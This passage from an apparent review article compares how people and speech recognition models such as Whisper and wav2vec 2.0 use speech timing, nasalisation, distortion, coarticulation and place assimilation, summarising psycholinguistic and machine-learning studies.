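where $s_i(t)$ is how much the experimenters stretched window $t$ on trial $i$, and $N_w$ is the number of trials with answer $w$. If the speed in a window makes no difference, the average stretch should be about the same for both answers. If that window was on average slower in the trials answered "pill", slowing it made "pill" more likely. The averages for all 13 windows together form a *kernel*, which shows when speed matters and in which direction.

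When speech was slower between about 800 and 300 milliseconds before the word, listeners were more likely to choose "pill", presumably because the vowel seemed short by comparison. Slower speech in the last 100 to 200 milliseconds had the opposite effect, making "peel" more likely. Tuttösí and colleagues call this pattern a scissor shape because the kernels for the two answers cross. The pattern appeared in native English speakers and in French, Mandarin and Japanese speakers who had learned English, and again with a pair of French words. The researchers tested each time window separately without correcting for the number of tests, so the evidence for any one window is weaker than the evidence for the overall pattern, which recurred in six groups. *I Know You're Listening* (2025), which describes reverse-correlation experiments with the same words and languages, reports weaker effects for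 pitch than for speech rate.

Reverse correlation would suit a speech recognition model well. The recordings vary at random, so the method works even if the model always responds to the same recording in the same way. The experimenter could also use the model's probabilities instead of only its answers.

### Stretched vowels help people more than Whisper

Tuttösí and colleagues then tested whether the pattern affected words with clear vowels. French speakers recognised "peel" 76.8 percent of the time at normal speed. They recognised it 98.4 percent of the time when the sentence before it was faster and the word itself slower, and 43.2 percent when the sentence was slower and the word faster. The same changes made almost no difference to native English speakers.

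The exception was "fool", which the speech synthesiser had accidentally given an unclear vowel. Native speakers recognised it 32 percent of the time at normal speed and 66.4 percent with the helpful timing. Timing also affected native speakers' recognition of "peel" and "pill" when the researchers added distortion, echo and crowd noise. Native speakers apparently use duration when they can't rely on vowel quality.

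The researchers then built a speech synthesiser that stretched only the words with the longer vowel of each pair, such as "peel", "fool" and "cot", along with the sounds around them. They tested it on 56 French speakers, who heard sentences such as "She kept mentioning cot during the conversation" and chose the word they had heard from four written options. In sentences with one test word, this selective stretching reduced errors on the longer vowels from 60.2 to 29.5 percent. Slowing the whole sentence reduced these errors to 37.6 percent but raised errors on the shorter vowels from 16.9 to 29.7 percent.

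Whisper received the same 32 sentences and 41 similar ones. The article does not give the model's size. Whisper got 21.4 percent of the test words wrong at the baseline speed. The targeted stretching that had helped the French speakers barely reduced this figure, while stretching everything reduced it to 16.4 percent. The improvement from stretching everything was only just statistically significant in the sentences with one test word (p = 0.043). Tuttösí and colleagues conclude that Whisper does not use duration in the way people do.

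The types of error suggest that duration may have helped Whisper to choose between the two vowels, while the stretching caused new mistakes elsewhere in the word. At the baseline speed, 28.6 percent of Whisper's errors were words outside the pair, such as "peak" for "peel". The share rose to 70.8 percent with targeted stretching and 68.4 percent with everything stretched. If these are shares of all the errors on test words, confusions within a pair, such as "pill" for "peel", fell from about 15 percent of test words to about 5 or 6 percent under both kinds of stretching. The French speakers could not make most of the new mistakes that Whisper made, because they had only four options.

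The baseline sentences were also fast, lasting 75 percent of the synthesiser's normal duration, while the fully stretched sentences lasted 120 percent. Whisper may have benefited simply because the speech was no longer so fast. The researchers did not run the random versions of "I heard them say …" through Whisper, which would have shown more directly how timing affects its choice between "peel" and "pill". They leave open whether the difference from people comes from Whisper's design or from training data with too little variation in speed. Their practical advice holds in either case, because many engineers use speech recognisers to judge how intelligible synthetic speech is, and here that method would have favoured slowing everything down, which made the shorter vowels harder for the French speakers.

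### Nasal vowels in wav2vec 2.0

English speakers begin to let air through the nose before they reach the final consonant of "ben", so the vowel becomes nasalised. This coarticulation often lets listeners tell "ben" from "bed" before they hear the last consonant. Zellou, Kim and Gendrot (2024), in *Comparing human and machine's use of coarticulatory vowel nasalization for linguistic classification*, tested whether wav2vec 2.0's embeddings contain enough information to do the same.

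The researchers recorded five such pairs from 60 speakers, generated the same words with 36 synthetic voices, and cut off the final consonants. Then 166 listeners heard what remained, followed by a burst of noise, and chose between the two words. To test the model, the researchers took embeddings from layer 18 of the large version of wav2vec 2.0, which had only been pretrained. They trained a classifier on 54,232 examples from other recordings to decide whether a vowel came before a nasal consonant. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

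| Vowel and voice | Listeners | Classifier on wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasalised, human voice | 71.7 | 80.7 |
| Not nasalised, human voice | 93.1 | 93.3 |
| Nasalised, synthetic voice | 47.6 | 89.4 |
| Not nasalised, synthetic voice | 91.5 | 51.7 |

The listeners and the classifier had similar overall accuracy, at 78.5 and 80.8 percent, but made opposite errors on the synthetic voices. Zellou and colleagues infer that nasalisation in synthetic speech is ambiguous for people but not for wav2vec 2.0. The table also supports another reading, that the two were about equally good at telling the synthetic vowels apart but the classifier was much more inclined to answer "nasal". Listeners gave that answer for 47.6 percent of the nasalised synthetic vowels and 8.5 percent of the others, a difference of 39 percentage points. The classifier gave it for 89.4 and 48.3 percent, a difference of 41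 points.

Zellou and colleagues measured several acoustic properties of each nasalised vowel and tested how they related to the accuracy of the listeners and the classifier. Listeners did better when the vowel was long, when its lowest formant was low in frequency, and when that formant was weak compared with a low-frequency resonance of the nose. The classifier's accuracy was significantly related only to spectral tilt, a measure of the balance between high and low frequencies. Spectral tilt had no detectable effect on the listeners.

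These results don't show that wav2vec 2.0 ignores the other cues. The listeners gave 13,670 answers to nasalised vowels and the classifier only 480, so the classifier's coefficients are much less certain. The coefficient for the frequency of the lowest formant was almost the same for both, at −0.40 for listeners and −0.41 for the classifier, but only the listeners' was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in spectral tilt, with a coefficient of −0.04 for listeners and 0.92 for the classifier.

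The classifier is also a probe, so it may use information that wav2vec 2.0 does not. Its training examples included the consonants after the vowels, but the test recordings did not. Because the researchers measured natural variation in the vowels rather than changing one property at a time, spectral tilt may be a proxy for another property that varied with it. Zellou and colleagues suggest an experiment with a grid of synthetic vowels, which would settle this.

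### Seven ways to distort speech

Psychologists have studied distorted speech since at least 1950. Each distortion removes some of the information in the signal. Most work on short windows of the recording, so experimenters can vary the window length to find the timescale on which the lost information matters. In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) applied seven of these distortions to four speech recognisers.

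Two of the distortions depend on the distinction between a sound's envelope and its fine structure. When an experimenter splits speech into frequency bands, the *envelope* of each band is the slow rise and fall in its loudness, and the *fine structure* is the rapid vibration underneath.

| Distortion | What the experimenter does | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Puts the samples of the digital recording in random order within each window | Order and the mix of frequencies within the window | Overall loudness of each window |
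| Locally reversed | Plays each window backwards | Order within the window | Mix of frequencies in each window |
| Time-warped | Speeds up or slows down the speech without changing its pitch | Normal durations | Order and mix of frequencies |
| Interrupted | Silences part of each window or covers it with noise | Speech in the affected parts | Speech in between |
| Mosaic | Averages the envelope over blocks of time and frequency, then uses noise for the fine structure | Fine structure and any detail smaller than a block | A coarse, "pixelated" pattern |
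| Chimeric | Joins the envelope of speech to the fine structure of noise, or the reverse | Whichever part came from the noise | Whichever part came from the speech |
| Repackaged | Speeds up the speech in each window and adds silence after it | Normal durations within the window | All the speech and, with enough silence, its overall rhythm |

### Where four recognisers resemble listeners, and where they fail

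The four recognisers were wav2vec 2.0, DeepSpeech, Silero and Fairseq S2T. DeepSpeech is a recurrent network, which processes sound step by step. Silero is purely convolutional, and Fairseq S2T has a transformer encoder and decoder. All four had trained on the same collection of audiobooks, and they recognised about 80 percent of the words in undistorted recordings.

Adolfi and colleagues plotted word error rate against the strength or timescale of each distortion and checked by eye whether the curve had the same shape as in published experiments on people. A model could therefore resemble people even if it made more errors overall. They did not calculate how closely the shapes agreed, so calling two curves similar is a matter of judgement.

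They judged the human and model curves similar for five of the seven distortions. People understand locally reversed speech perfectly with windows of 5 to 50 milliseconds and can still follow some of it beyond 100 milliseconds, and the models' curves were close to this. Shuffling did far more harm, and all four models failed once the windows reached about 2 milliseconds. With time-warped speech, the models did worst at four times and a quarter of the normal speed, and like people they lost accuracy faster when speech was sped up than when it was slowed down. Mosaic speech was easier for both people and models than reversed speech on the same timescale. In chimeric speech, adding frequency bands helped both when the envelope came from speech, and harmed both when only the fine structure did.

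Models differed in how well they recognized interrupted speech. People can understand most of a recording with half of it removed if the interruptions are brief and frequent enough. As the interruptions became shorter, some models' accuracy fell to its lowest point between 1,000 and 100 milliseconds, then recovered to its best at about 50 milliseconds and below. Human accuracy, by contrast, is good at intermediate lengths and worst at moderately short ones. Wav2vec 2.0 came closest to the human pattern, although its error rates still differed from those of people.

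None of the four models resembled people on repackaged speech, which is sped up and then has silence added. For example, 200 milliseconds of speech might be compressed into 100 milliseconds and followed by 100 milliseconds of silence. The silence contains no information about the words, yet it helps people considerably. In the human experiments, speech compressed to about a third of its length was hardest to understand with no silence added. Recognition improved as the silence approached the amount needed to restore the original duration, then got worse with more. The models only got worse as the silence increased. Adolfi and colleagues also tried other compression rates and window lengths and found no improvement.

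One explanation for the human result is that brain rhythms help divide speech into syllables, and the silence realigns the syllables with those rhythms. Another is that silence restores the spacing of loud and quiet moments that listeners use as landmarks. A third is that the brain processes speech on two timescales at once, roughly 25 to 50 and 150 to 250 milliseconds, so it can use the longer one when compression distorts the shorter. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the models lack any such mechanism, and that different training or larger networks would not fix the problem.

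Their experiments don't establish that last claim, because they didn't involve retraining any model. Four quite different designs failed in the same way, which suggests that the details of the design are not to blame. But all four models had also trained on the same clearly read audiobooks, which never contain fast speech interrupted by silence several times a second. People haven't practised on repackaged speech either, but they have heard speech through echoes, bad telephone lines and other people's conversations. Training one of these models on more varied recordings would test more fairly whether its design is the obstacle.

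### Newer models in noise

In *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021) had already compared several recognisers with people on a series of hearing tests. All the recognisers used fine structure and the regular vibration of the voice differently from people. The more recent and accurate systems tended to perform more like people, and Adolfi and colleagues note that the closest was again a model pretrained on untranscribed audio.

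Whisper came later and had far more training data. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared wav2vec 2.0 and the base and large versions of Whisper with native British English listeners. The recordings contained either steady noise with the same frequencies as speech or pub noise, at several levels, and some of the recorded speakers wore face masks. The listeners did better than wav2vec 2.0 and the base version of Whisper. The large version did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it did about as well as they did.

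The sentences had no context and their words were hard to predict, so Whisper's knowledge of likely word sequences can explain only part of this result. Training data probably explains much of it. According to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, wav2vec 2.0 was trained on 960 hours (40 days) of English, the default Whisper on more than 75 years of speech, and the large version that outperformed people on more than 500 years.

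Other comparisons are less favourable to Whisper. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) reports that it matched or exceeded people at recognising non-native speech, but *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* specifies that only the large version did so, and only in fairly weak noise. The latter paper also cites an experiment in which echo alone raised Whisper's word error rate by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on model size.

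Whisper also has trouble with some of the more artificial distortions. *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments* (2024) tested it on noise-vocoded speech, which keeps the envelopes of a few frequency bands and replaces the fine structure with noise, much like one kind of chimera. Whisper did well with 16 or 64 bands. With a single band, its character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, approached 2. With eight people talking in the background, together 10 decibels louder than the speaker, the rate was about 3. A rate above 1 means that the model made more errors than there are letters in the correct transcript, which is only possible if it writes a lot of text that the speaker didn't say. A network trained to recognise both the speaker and the words had a rate of about 1 in the same babble, although Whisper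 was better on clean speech.

These comparisons use noise, echo, masks and vocoding, but they don't test whether Whisper, like people, recognizes compressed speech better when silence follows it. Of the older tests, this is still the most informative one to repeat on a newer model, because good performance in ordinary noise gives no reason to expect that improvement.

### Why the same score can come from different cues

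Adolfi and colleagues point out that a model and a listener may lose accuracy at the same point without using the same information. If the important parts of many photographs were always in the middle, covering the middle would harm any system that recognises photographs, however it processes them. Similarly, local reversal may harm people and models on the same timescale because that is where speech carries its information. The similar curves would then be evidence about speech, but very little evidence about how people or models process it.

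A distortion also removes many cues at once. Noise can hide the formants of "peel" while leaving its duration audible, so two systems could both score 80 percent, one by using the word's length and the other by using what remains of the vowel quality. The experimenter would have to vary duration and vowel quality independently in the noisy speech to tell them apart.

A model's errors are often more informative than its score. In Patman and Chodroff's experiment, people who couldn't understand a whole sentence usually wrote grammatical fragments of it. Wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish in the hardest conditions, while Whisper tended to write complete sentences with wrong words in the gaps. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* likewise reports that Whisper was as accurate as people but that its answers differed substantially from theirs, especially in loud noise.

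A model's tolerance also depends on the kind of damage. Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025), in *Under the Hood*, found that wav2vec 2.0 restored single sounds hidden by noise or silence better than Whisper large-v3 did, even though Whisper is usually stronger in everyday noise. They also describe two experiments by other researchers which suggest that Whisper deals with noise in an unfamiliar way. In one, the embeddings in Whisper's late layers still contained information about the type of background sound, and Whisper generally transcribed speech better against the types that a classifier could identify from those embeddings. In the other, noise designed to mislead Whisper substantially reduced its accuracy despite being 35 to 45 decibels weaker than the speech, a level people hardly notice.

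The native speakers in the speech-timing study relied more on duration when noise made vowel quality unreliable. Tuttösí and colleagues did not test Whisper on the noisy recordings, so it isn't known whether Whisper does the same.

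## Do neighbouring sounds change how a model classifies an ambiguous one?

When people hear a sound halfway between /l/ and /r/, their answer depends on the consonant before it. Massaro and Cohen (1983), in *Phonological context in speech perception*, synthesised seven sounds from /l/ to /r/ by lowering the starting frequency of the third formant. They put each sound between a consonant and the vowel of "see" and asked students to identify the syllable. The students heard the ambiguous sounds more often as /r/ after /t/ and more often as /l/ after /s/, which is consistent with English phonotactics, since English allows "tr" and "sl" but not "tl" or "sr".

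The acoustics of the /t/ might also have affected how the ear registered the next sound. To check this, Massaro and Cohen made two versions of the syllables. In one, the third formant during the first consonant matched that of the following sound, and in the other it had a fixed value. The effect of context was about the same in both. Only three students heard each version, though, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

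A second experiment with seven new students gave the same result. Massaro and Cohen described the answers with a formula in which the sound and its context contribute independently:

$$P(\text{r}) = \frac{TC}{TC + (1-T)(1-C)}$$

$T$ is how much the sound itself resembles /r/, and $C$ is how strongly the preceding consonant supports /r/, both from 0 to 1. The best-fitting value of $C$ was about 0.8 after /t/ and just under 0.1 after /s/. Rounding these values to 0.8 and 0.1, listeners would report /r/ for a completely ambiguous sound ($T$ = 0.5) 80 percent of the time after /t/ and 10 percent after /s/. For a very clear /r/ ($T$ = 0.99), they would report it nearly 100 percent of the time after /t/ and 92 percent after /s/. The preceding consonant therefore matters much more when the sound is ambiguous than when it is clear.

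It is less certain whether the students followed a rule against "tl" or were influenced by having heard "tr" far more often. Massaro and Cohen also tested /p/, which can precede either sound, and /v/, which can precede neither. A listener who only followed rules should treat these two contexts alike, but the students reported slightly more /r/ after /p/. This could be because English has more words with "pr" than "pl", or because /p/ and /v/ differ acoustically.

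Listeners also use sounds that come later. In a third experiment, the first consonant varied between /b/ and /d/. Students reported /d/ 45 percent of the time when the next sound was most like /l/ and 61 percent when it was most like /r/, which fits the rule that English words can't begin with "dl".

### A similar bias in wav2vec 2.0

De Heer Kloots and Zuidema made their 11-step continua in two synthetic American voices, one male and one female. The ambiguous sound followed /t/, /s/, /v/ or nothing. They looked most closely at the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 model, fine-tuned to output English letters.

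With no consonant in front, the model's preference changed from "L" to "R" at step 5. It changed at step 4 after /t/ and at step 6 after /s/, averaged over the two voices. Both shifts are in the direction English phonotactics predicts, and the effect of context tended to be largest for the most ambiguous sounds, as it is in people. But each shift is only one step, and the result comes from only one continuum per context in each voice. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema reported no statistical test of whether the result should hold for other voices.

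De Heer Kloots and Zuidema then compared the embeddings after /t/ and after /s/ in every layer. The preceding consonant had no effect in the first transformer layer. The bias emerged around the fourth layer and remained high up to the output. A model that had only been pretrained developed a weaker bias at about the same depth. That model had never been trained on letters, so the researchers suggest that guessing hidden stretches of sound could be enough for a network to learn which consonants go together in English.

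The untrained network and the one trained on non-speech audio had no noticeable peak in their layer profiles. To compare every model and method, the researchers also computed a summary score, the largest difference between the /t/ and /s/ contexts at any step of the continuum. These scores separate the models less clearly. The largest of several noisy measurements will often be high by chance, and the two control networks did sometimes get high scores. The full profiles are therefore stronger evidence of a learned bias than the summary scores. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema call the experiments exploratory and say a general conclusion would need a greater variety of contexts.

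### Mandarin tones

A neighbouring sound can also change how a speaker pronounces a sound, which is called coarticulation. Listeners adjust for this, and psychologists call the adjustment compensation for coarticulation. Kirby and colleagues tested whether wav2vec 2.0 does the same with Mandarin tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words. For example, "ba" means "take" with Tone 3, which is low and falling, and "father" with Tone 4, which falls from a high pitch.

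Mandarin Tones 1 and 2 end high. The speaker's pitch takes time to come down, so a Tone 3 that follows one of them starts higher than usual and resembles a Tone 4. Tone 4 ends low, so a second Tone 4 right after it starts lower than usual and resembles a Tone 3. In *The influence of preceding speech and nonspeech contexts on Mandarin tone identification*, Zhang, Ding and Lee (2022) played people syllables with tones between Tone 3 and Tone 4. The listeners reported Tone 3 more often after Tones 1 and 2 than after Tone 4, as they should if they were allowing for the preceding tone.

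Kirby and colleagues made similar 14-step continua from natural recordings. They tested a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on 1,000 hours of untranscribed Mandarin, and a version fine-tuned on 178 hours of transcribed speech.

The pretrained model's embedding similarities showed no compensation in any layer. Adding a syllable in front changed them slightly, but that syllable's tone made no difference. After fine-tuning, some compensation appeared in the later layers, where ambiguous syllables that followed Tone 1 were more similar to Tone 3. This shift was small compared with the human one. The model's results after Tone 2 also resembled those after Tone 4, while people respond after Tone 2 much as they do after Tone 1. People's answers to isolated syllables fall between their answers in the different contexts, but the model's embeddings did not show this pattern.

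Probes showed some compensation even with the pretrained model's embeddings, and their outputs were most like people's responses in layer 8 of the fine-tuned model. Embedding similarity did not detect this compensation, possibly because Kirby and colleagues used the two ends of each continuum as the reference sounds. If a preceding Tone 1 moved the embeddings of all 14 steps by the same amount, the references would move too, and the similarity score would hardly change. A probe's boundary stays in the same place, so the same shift would affect its output.

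However, the probes' results are not straightforward evidence of compensation. Context already had a mild effect on the output of the convolutional layers, which process only 25 milliseconds at a time and so have almost no access to the preceding syllable. Kirby and colleagues cut each target syllable from natural speech together with its neighbour, then changed the target's pitch and duration. Other traces of the neighbour may have remained in the target, and the probes could have used those.

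The probes also failed on isolated syllables. Their classifications didn't shift from Tone 4 to Tone 3 along the continuum in the usual S-shaped curve with either model. Their bias towards Tone 4 with the fine-tuned model wasn't general, because their errors on ordinary speech leaned towards Tone 3. Kirby and colleagues point out that many speakers end a Tone 3 with a rise before a pause, and the test syllables lacked this rise. But the recordings in the human experiment lacked it too, and those listeners had no comparable difficulty.

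Although compensation was missing, other studies found that pretrained models encode both tone and context. De la Fuente and Jurafsky (2024), in *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models*, found that wav2vec 2.0 represents tones most strongly in the middle third of the network. Models also represented the features of their training language better, because of how the transformer layers use context. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) concludes that pretrained models encode neighbouring sounds in separate parts of the embedding, according to their position. So an embedding could contain the preceding tone without this changing how the network represents the current one. Kirby and colleagues therefore distinguish between encoding context and compensating for it.

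### Is pretraining enough?

The two studies seem to give opposite answers, but they differ in many ways.

| | English consonants | Mandarin tones |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sound | Between /l/ and /r/ | Between Tone 3 and Tone 4 |
| What the context affects | Which sound is likely | How each tone sounds |
| Voices | 2 synthetic | 40 human, with altered pitch |
| Continua | 8 | About 13,700 |
| Statistics | No test reported | Regression that allows for differences between speakers |
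| Main comparison | After /t/ against after /s/ | Each context against the isolated syllable |
| Pretraining alone | Weak bias | No compensation in embedding similarities |
| After fine-tuning | Stronger bias | Weak compensation, unlike people's |

The Mandarin study used the stricter criterion. If Kirby and colleagues had compared only Tone 1 with Tone 4, as de Heer Kloots and Zuidema compared /t/ with /s/, the fine-tuned model would have passed. The pretrained model would have failed under either criterion, so the choice of baseline can't explain the main disagreement.

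Kirby and colleagues suggest that tones are harder because a syllable's pitch depends on the speaker's range, the sentence's intonation and nearby consonants, as well as on the tone and its neighbours. A high starting pitch can therefore have many causes besides the preceding tone. The difference between /l/ and /r/ probably varies less across speakers and contexts. Kirby and colleagues attribute the partial success after fine-tuning to the transcripts, which give the model information about tone categories. For example, written Mandarin has different characters for "take" and "father", so a model has to use tone or the surrounding words to choose the right one.

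The kind of context may matter as well. Sonderegger and Yu (2010), in *A rational account of perceptual compensation for coarticulation*, calculated where an ideal listener would place the boundary between two categories. In context $k$, it is at

$$b_k = \frac{\mu_{1,k}+\mu_{2,k}}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_{1,k}-\mu_{2,k}}\,\ln\frac{f_{2,k}}{f_{1,k}}$$

where $\mu_{1,k}$ and $\mu_{2,k}$ are the average pronunciations of the two categories in that context, $f_{1,k}$ and $f_{2,k}$ are how often each occurs there, and $\sigma^2$ is the variation within a category.

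Phonotactics affects how often one sound follows another. Suppose /r/ averages step 8 on a continuum and /l/ averages step 2, each with a variance of 3. If the two are equally common, the boundary between them is at step 5. If /r/ is ten times as common after /t/, the boundary moves to about step 3.8, and if /l/ is ten times as common after /s/, it moves to about step 6.2.

Coarticulation changes a tone's average pitch. If Tones 3 and 4 both start 20 hertz higher after Tone 1 than after Tone 4, the boundary between them should also be 20 hertz higher, even if both tones are equally common in each context. The English experiment therefore mainly tested whether the model had learned which sounds tend to follow which, while the Mandarin experiment tested whether it adjusted for the effect of a neighbouring tone on pronunciation.

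Pretraining may encourage a model to learn which sounds are likely to follow each other more than to adjust for a neighbouring tone. To guess a hidden sound after /t/, it helps to know that /r/ is likely and /l/ is not. It also helps to know that a Tone 3 starts high after Tone 1, but the model still has to identify the sound that was actually there, including its high start. The task doesn't require it to treat this unusual Tone 3 like an ordinary one. Training on transcription does encourage this, because both are written the same way.

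An experiment with English consonants could separate this explanation from the one about the variability of pitch. When people say /g/ after "al", the /l/ draws the tongue forward, so the /g/ sounds more like a /d/. Listeners compensate by reporting "ga" more often after "al" than after "ar". English allows all four combinations, so the effect doesn't depend on a phonotactic restriction. A researcher could play one pretrained English model a "da" to "ga" continuum after "al" and "ar", and the /l/ to /r/ continuum after /t/ and /s/. Both tests would use dozens of human voices, with the isolated syllables as a baseline.

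If the pretrained model's boundary shifted in both tests, tones would seem to be the difficulty. If it shifted only between /l/ and /r/, the model would have learned which sounds go together without learning to compensate for coarticulation. If it shifted in neither test, the original finding may have depended on the two synthetic voices. The researcher should also take some reference sounds from isolated syllables, so that embedding similarity could detect whether the whole continuum had moved.

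Such a test would not show which part of the network's activity causes the shift. Kirby and colleagues plan to add interchange interventions, which Pouw and colleagues have already used to study place assimilation. For tones, a researcher could replace the activity produced by a preceding Tone 1 with activity produced by a Tone 4, and check whether the model classified the next syllable differently.

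### Auditory contrast or knowledge of speech?

Psychologists disagree about why people compensate for coarticulation. One explanation is auditory contrast: after a high frequency, the next sound may seem lower than it is, much as a grey square looks darker on a white background. The third formant is high at the end of "al" and low at the end of "ar". Since a low third formant is typical of "ga", contrast would lead listeners to report "ga" more often after "al", even if they knew nothing about speech.

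Other explanations do involve such knowledge. According to gestural theories, listeners perceive or reconstruct the movements of the speaker's mouth and attribute the forward position of the tongue to the /l/. Alternatively, listeners may have learned from experience how neighbouring sounds affect each other.

Some of the best evidence for contrast comes from birds. Sonderegger and Yu describe an experiment in which Lotto, Kluender and Holt trained two Japanese quails to peck a key when they heard "da" and two others to peck when they heard "ga". The birds then heard ambiguous syllables after "al" or "ar". Those trained on "da" pecked more after "ar", and those trained on "ga" pecked more after "al". People's answers shift the same way. Quails don't speak, so knowledge of English or of how human mouths make sounds can't explain the birds' shift. In other experiments, pure tones in place of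 "al" and "ar" also shifted people's answers.

But contrast doesn't explain all the results. Zhang and colleagues found that non-speech sounds with the same pitch contours as the Mandarin syllables also shifted people's answers, but significantly less than speech did. Mitterer studied how Dutch listeners allow for the effect of a rounded vowel on a preceding /s/ or "sh" in *On the causes of compensation for coarticulation* (2006). Listeners didn't make this allowance when non-speech sounds replaced the vowel. But when a video of the speaker's lips led them to perceive a rounded vowel, their answers for the consonant changed too.

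Viswanathan, Rinzler and Kelty-Stephen (2024), in *Compensation for coarticulation despite a midway speaker change*, tested 76 listeners with a man's "da" to "ga" continuum after "al" or "ar". The usual shift appeared when the same man said the first syllable. When a woman said it, there was no significant shift overall, although one of the three groups of listeners may have shown a small one. Contrast predicts a larger shift with her voice, because her "al" and "ar" differed almost twice as much in third formant. In two earlier experiments with the same recordings, the shift averaged 7.6 percent in the one with a single speaker and 2.5 percent in the one with a change of speaker. A change of speaker may therefore weaken the effect without always removing it.

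*Compensation for coarticulation*, a 2010 article by Viswanathan, Magnuson and Fowler, reports a case in which accounts based on gestures and on contrast predicted opposite shifts, and people's answers matched the gestural account. Experience of a language also affects compensation. Sonderegger and Yu cite a finding that speakers of Shona, a language of southern Africa, compensated more for the vowels that affect neighbouring vowels more in Shona speech.

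An ideal listener's boundary depends only on how sounds vary with context, so Sonderegger and Yu's formula is compatible with either kind of mechanism. They recorded how speakers pronounce /a/ and /e/ before other vowels, and used the measurements to predict the answers of 18 listeners. The predicted and observed curves correlated at 0.987. The formula also correctly predicted the direction of the shift, which is stronger evidence because any two S-shaped curves that rise over the same range will have a high correlation.

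A speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 can help with this debate because it has no built-in version of the auditory adaptation that may cause contrast in people. If a pretrained model compensated for coarticulation, this would show that learning from sound can be enough, without that adaptation or a vocal tract.

A failure to compensate is harder to interpret. Kirby and colleagues conclude that prediction alone is unlikely to produce compensation for tones, and that some further kind of learning that leads to stable categories is needed. At least for consonants, that learning need not involve labelled examples, because infants compensate for the effect of /l/ and /r/ on the next consonant long before they can read. The pretrained model may lack labels, but it may equally lack something the ear provides.

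Kirby and colleagues also plan to play non-speech contexts to their models. Their network that learned only from non-speech audio would allow a closer counterpart to the quail experiment. A researcher could train a probe to tell clear "da" from clear "ga" using the network's embeddings, as the experimenters trained the birds, and then test it on ambiguous syllables after "al" and "ar". If the probe's classifications shifted as the birds' responses did, the network would show the effect without having learned from speech. Repeating the test with an untrained network would show whether the effect requires the network to be trained at all.

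## How does a model recognise "clean" when the speaker says "cleam pan"?

English speakers make /t/, /d/ and /n/ with the tip of the tongue behind the upper teeth. When the next word starts with a consonant made elsewhere in the mouth, they often make both consonants in that place. Before a consonant made by closing the lips, /n/ turns into [m], /d/ into [b] and /t/ into [p], so "bad beer" comes out as "bab beer". Before [k] and [g], which are made with the back of the tongue, "great cruise" becomes "greak cruise", and the /n/ of "green cup" becomes the last sound of "sing". Many languages have this kind of change, called place assimilation.

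In the experiments on /l/ and /r/, the sound was ambiguous, and a neighbouring consonant determined how the model interpreted it. Complete assimilation is a harder test because the speaker says a clear [m] and the model still has to write "n".

### How people might do it

The simplest explanation is lexical. Listeners compare what they hear with the words they know, and "clean" is the closest word to "cleam". They would then treat assimilation like any other noise, such as a slip of the tongue. Lahiri and Marslen-Wilson proposed a version in 1991 in which people's mental entry for a word leaves out some details of its sounds. If the entry for "clean" doesn't specify where the last consonant is made, "cleam" fits it. In both versions the next word makes no difference, so listeners should recover "clean" as often before "spoon" as before "pan".

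According to a phonological account, listeners know how speakers of their language change sounds, and they use that knowledge to undo the changes. Speakers can change /n/ to [m] before [p] but not before [s], so "pan" is a viable context for the change and "spoon" is an unviable one. Listeners should therefore recover "clean" from "cleam" more often before "pan" than before "spoon".

David Gow's phonetic account explains compensation without relying on knowledge of words or phonological rules. A partly assimilated consonant is articulated at both the tongue tip and the lips. If the listener attributes the closed lips to the following [p], an /n/ remains. This account also predicts more compensation before "pan", but the process should work the same way for speakers of any language.

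People use the next sound to recognise an altered word. In a 1996 experiment by Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson, listeners more readily responded as if they had heard "wicked" after "wicke[b] prank" than after "wicke[b] game", where the [g] could not have caused the [b]. Later experiments with other tasks and languages gave similar results, and Pouw and colleagues conclude from them that a purely lexical mechanism can't explain human compensation.

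Listeners' compensation also depends on their language. French speakers don't assimilate place in this way, but they do assimilate voicing. They say "robe sale" ("dirty dress") as "ro[p] sale", because the [s] is voiceless. In 2009 Darcy, Ramus and colleagues tested both kinds of change on English and French listeners. The English listeners compensated mainly for place and the French listeners mainly for voicing, which Gow's account doesn't predict.

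Each listener heard a word on its own and in a sentence, and decided whether the sentence contained it. The speaker had deliberately said "clea[m]" before "spoon" as well as before "pan", and had said "clean" normally before "fork". The researchers combined the three conditions into a compensation index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{d_{\text{viable}} - d_{\text{unviable}}}{d_{\text{unchanged}} - d_{\text{unviable}}}$$

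Each $d$ is how often listeners said the sentence contained the word. The index is 1 if they accepted "clea[m] pan" as often as an unchanged "clean fork", and 0 if they accepted it no more often than "clea[m] spoon".

### Recognisers with no list of words

Jiang, Dunbar and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling Perceptual Effects of Phonology with ASR Systems*, played these recordings to an older kind of recogniser that has no neural network. It finds the sequence of speech sounds $q$ that best explains the recording $X$:

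$$\hat{q} = \arg\max_q \; P(X \mid q)\,P(q)$$

An acoustic model gives $P(X \mid q)$, the probability of the recording $X$ given the speech sounds $q$. A language model gives $P(q)$, which here is how common the sequence of sounds is. Because the two models are separate, an experimenter can simplify one without changing the other, which is impossible with a human listener and difficult with wav2vec 2.0.

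Jiang and colleagues built three acoustic models. One had a single pattern for each phoneme, another had different patterns depending on the neighbouring sounds, and the third also adapted to the speaker. They combined these with four language models. One had no information about sequences, and the other three used the frequencies of single sounds, pairs and triples, respectively. They trained English versions on 46 hours of speech and French versions on 36 hours. None of the models had a vocabulary.

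To imitate the human task, the researchers compared the recogniser's sound-by-sound probabilities for the word in the sentence with those for the word on its own. They counted the result as a "yes" if the two sets of probabilities were similar enough.

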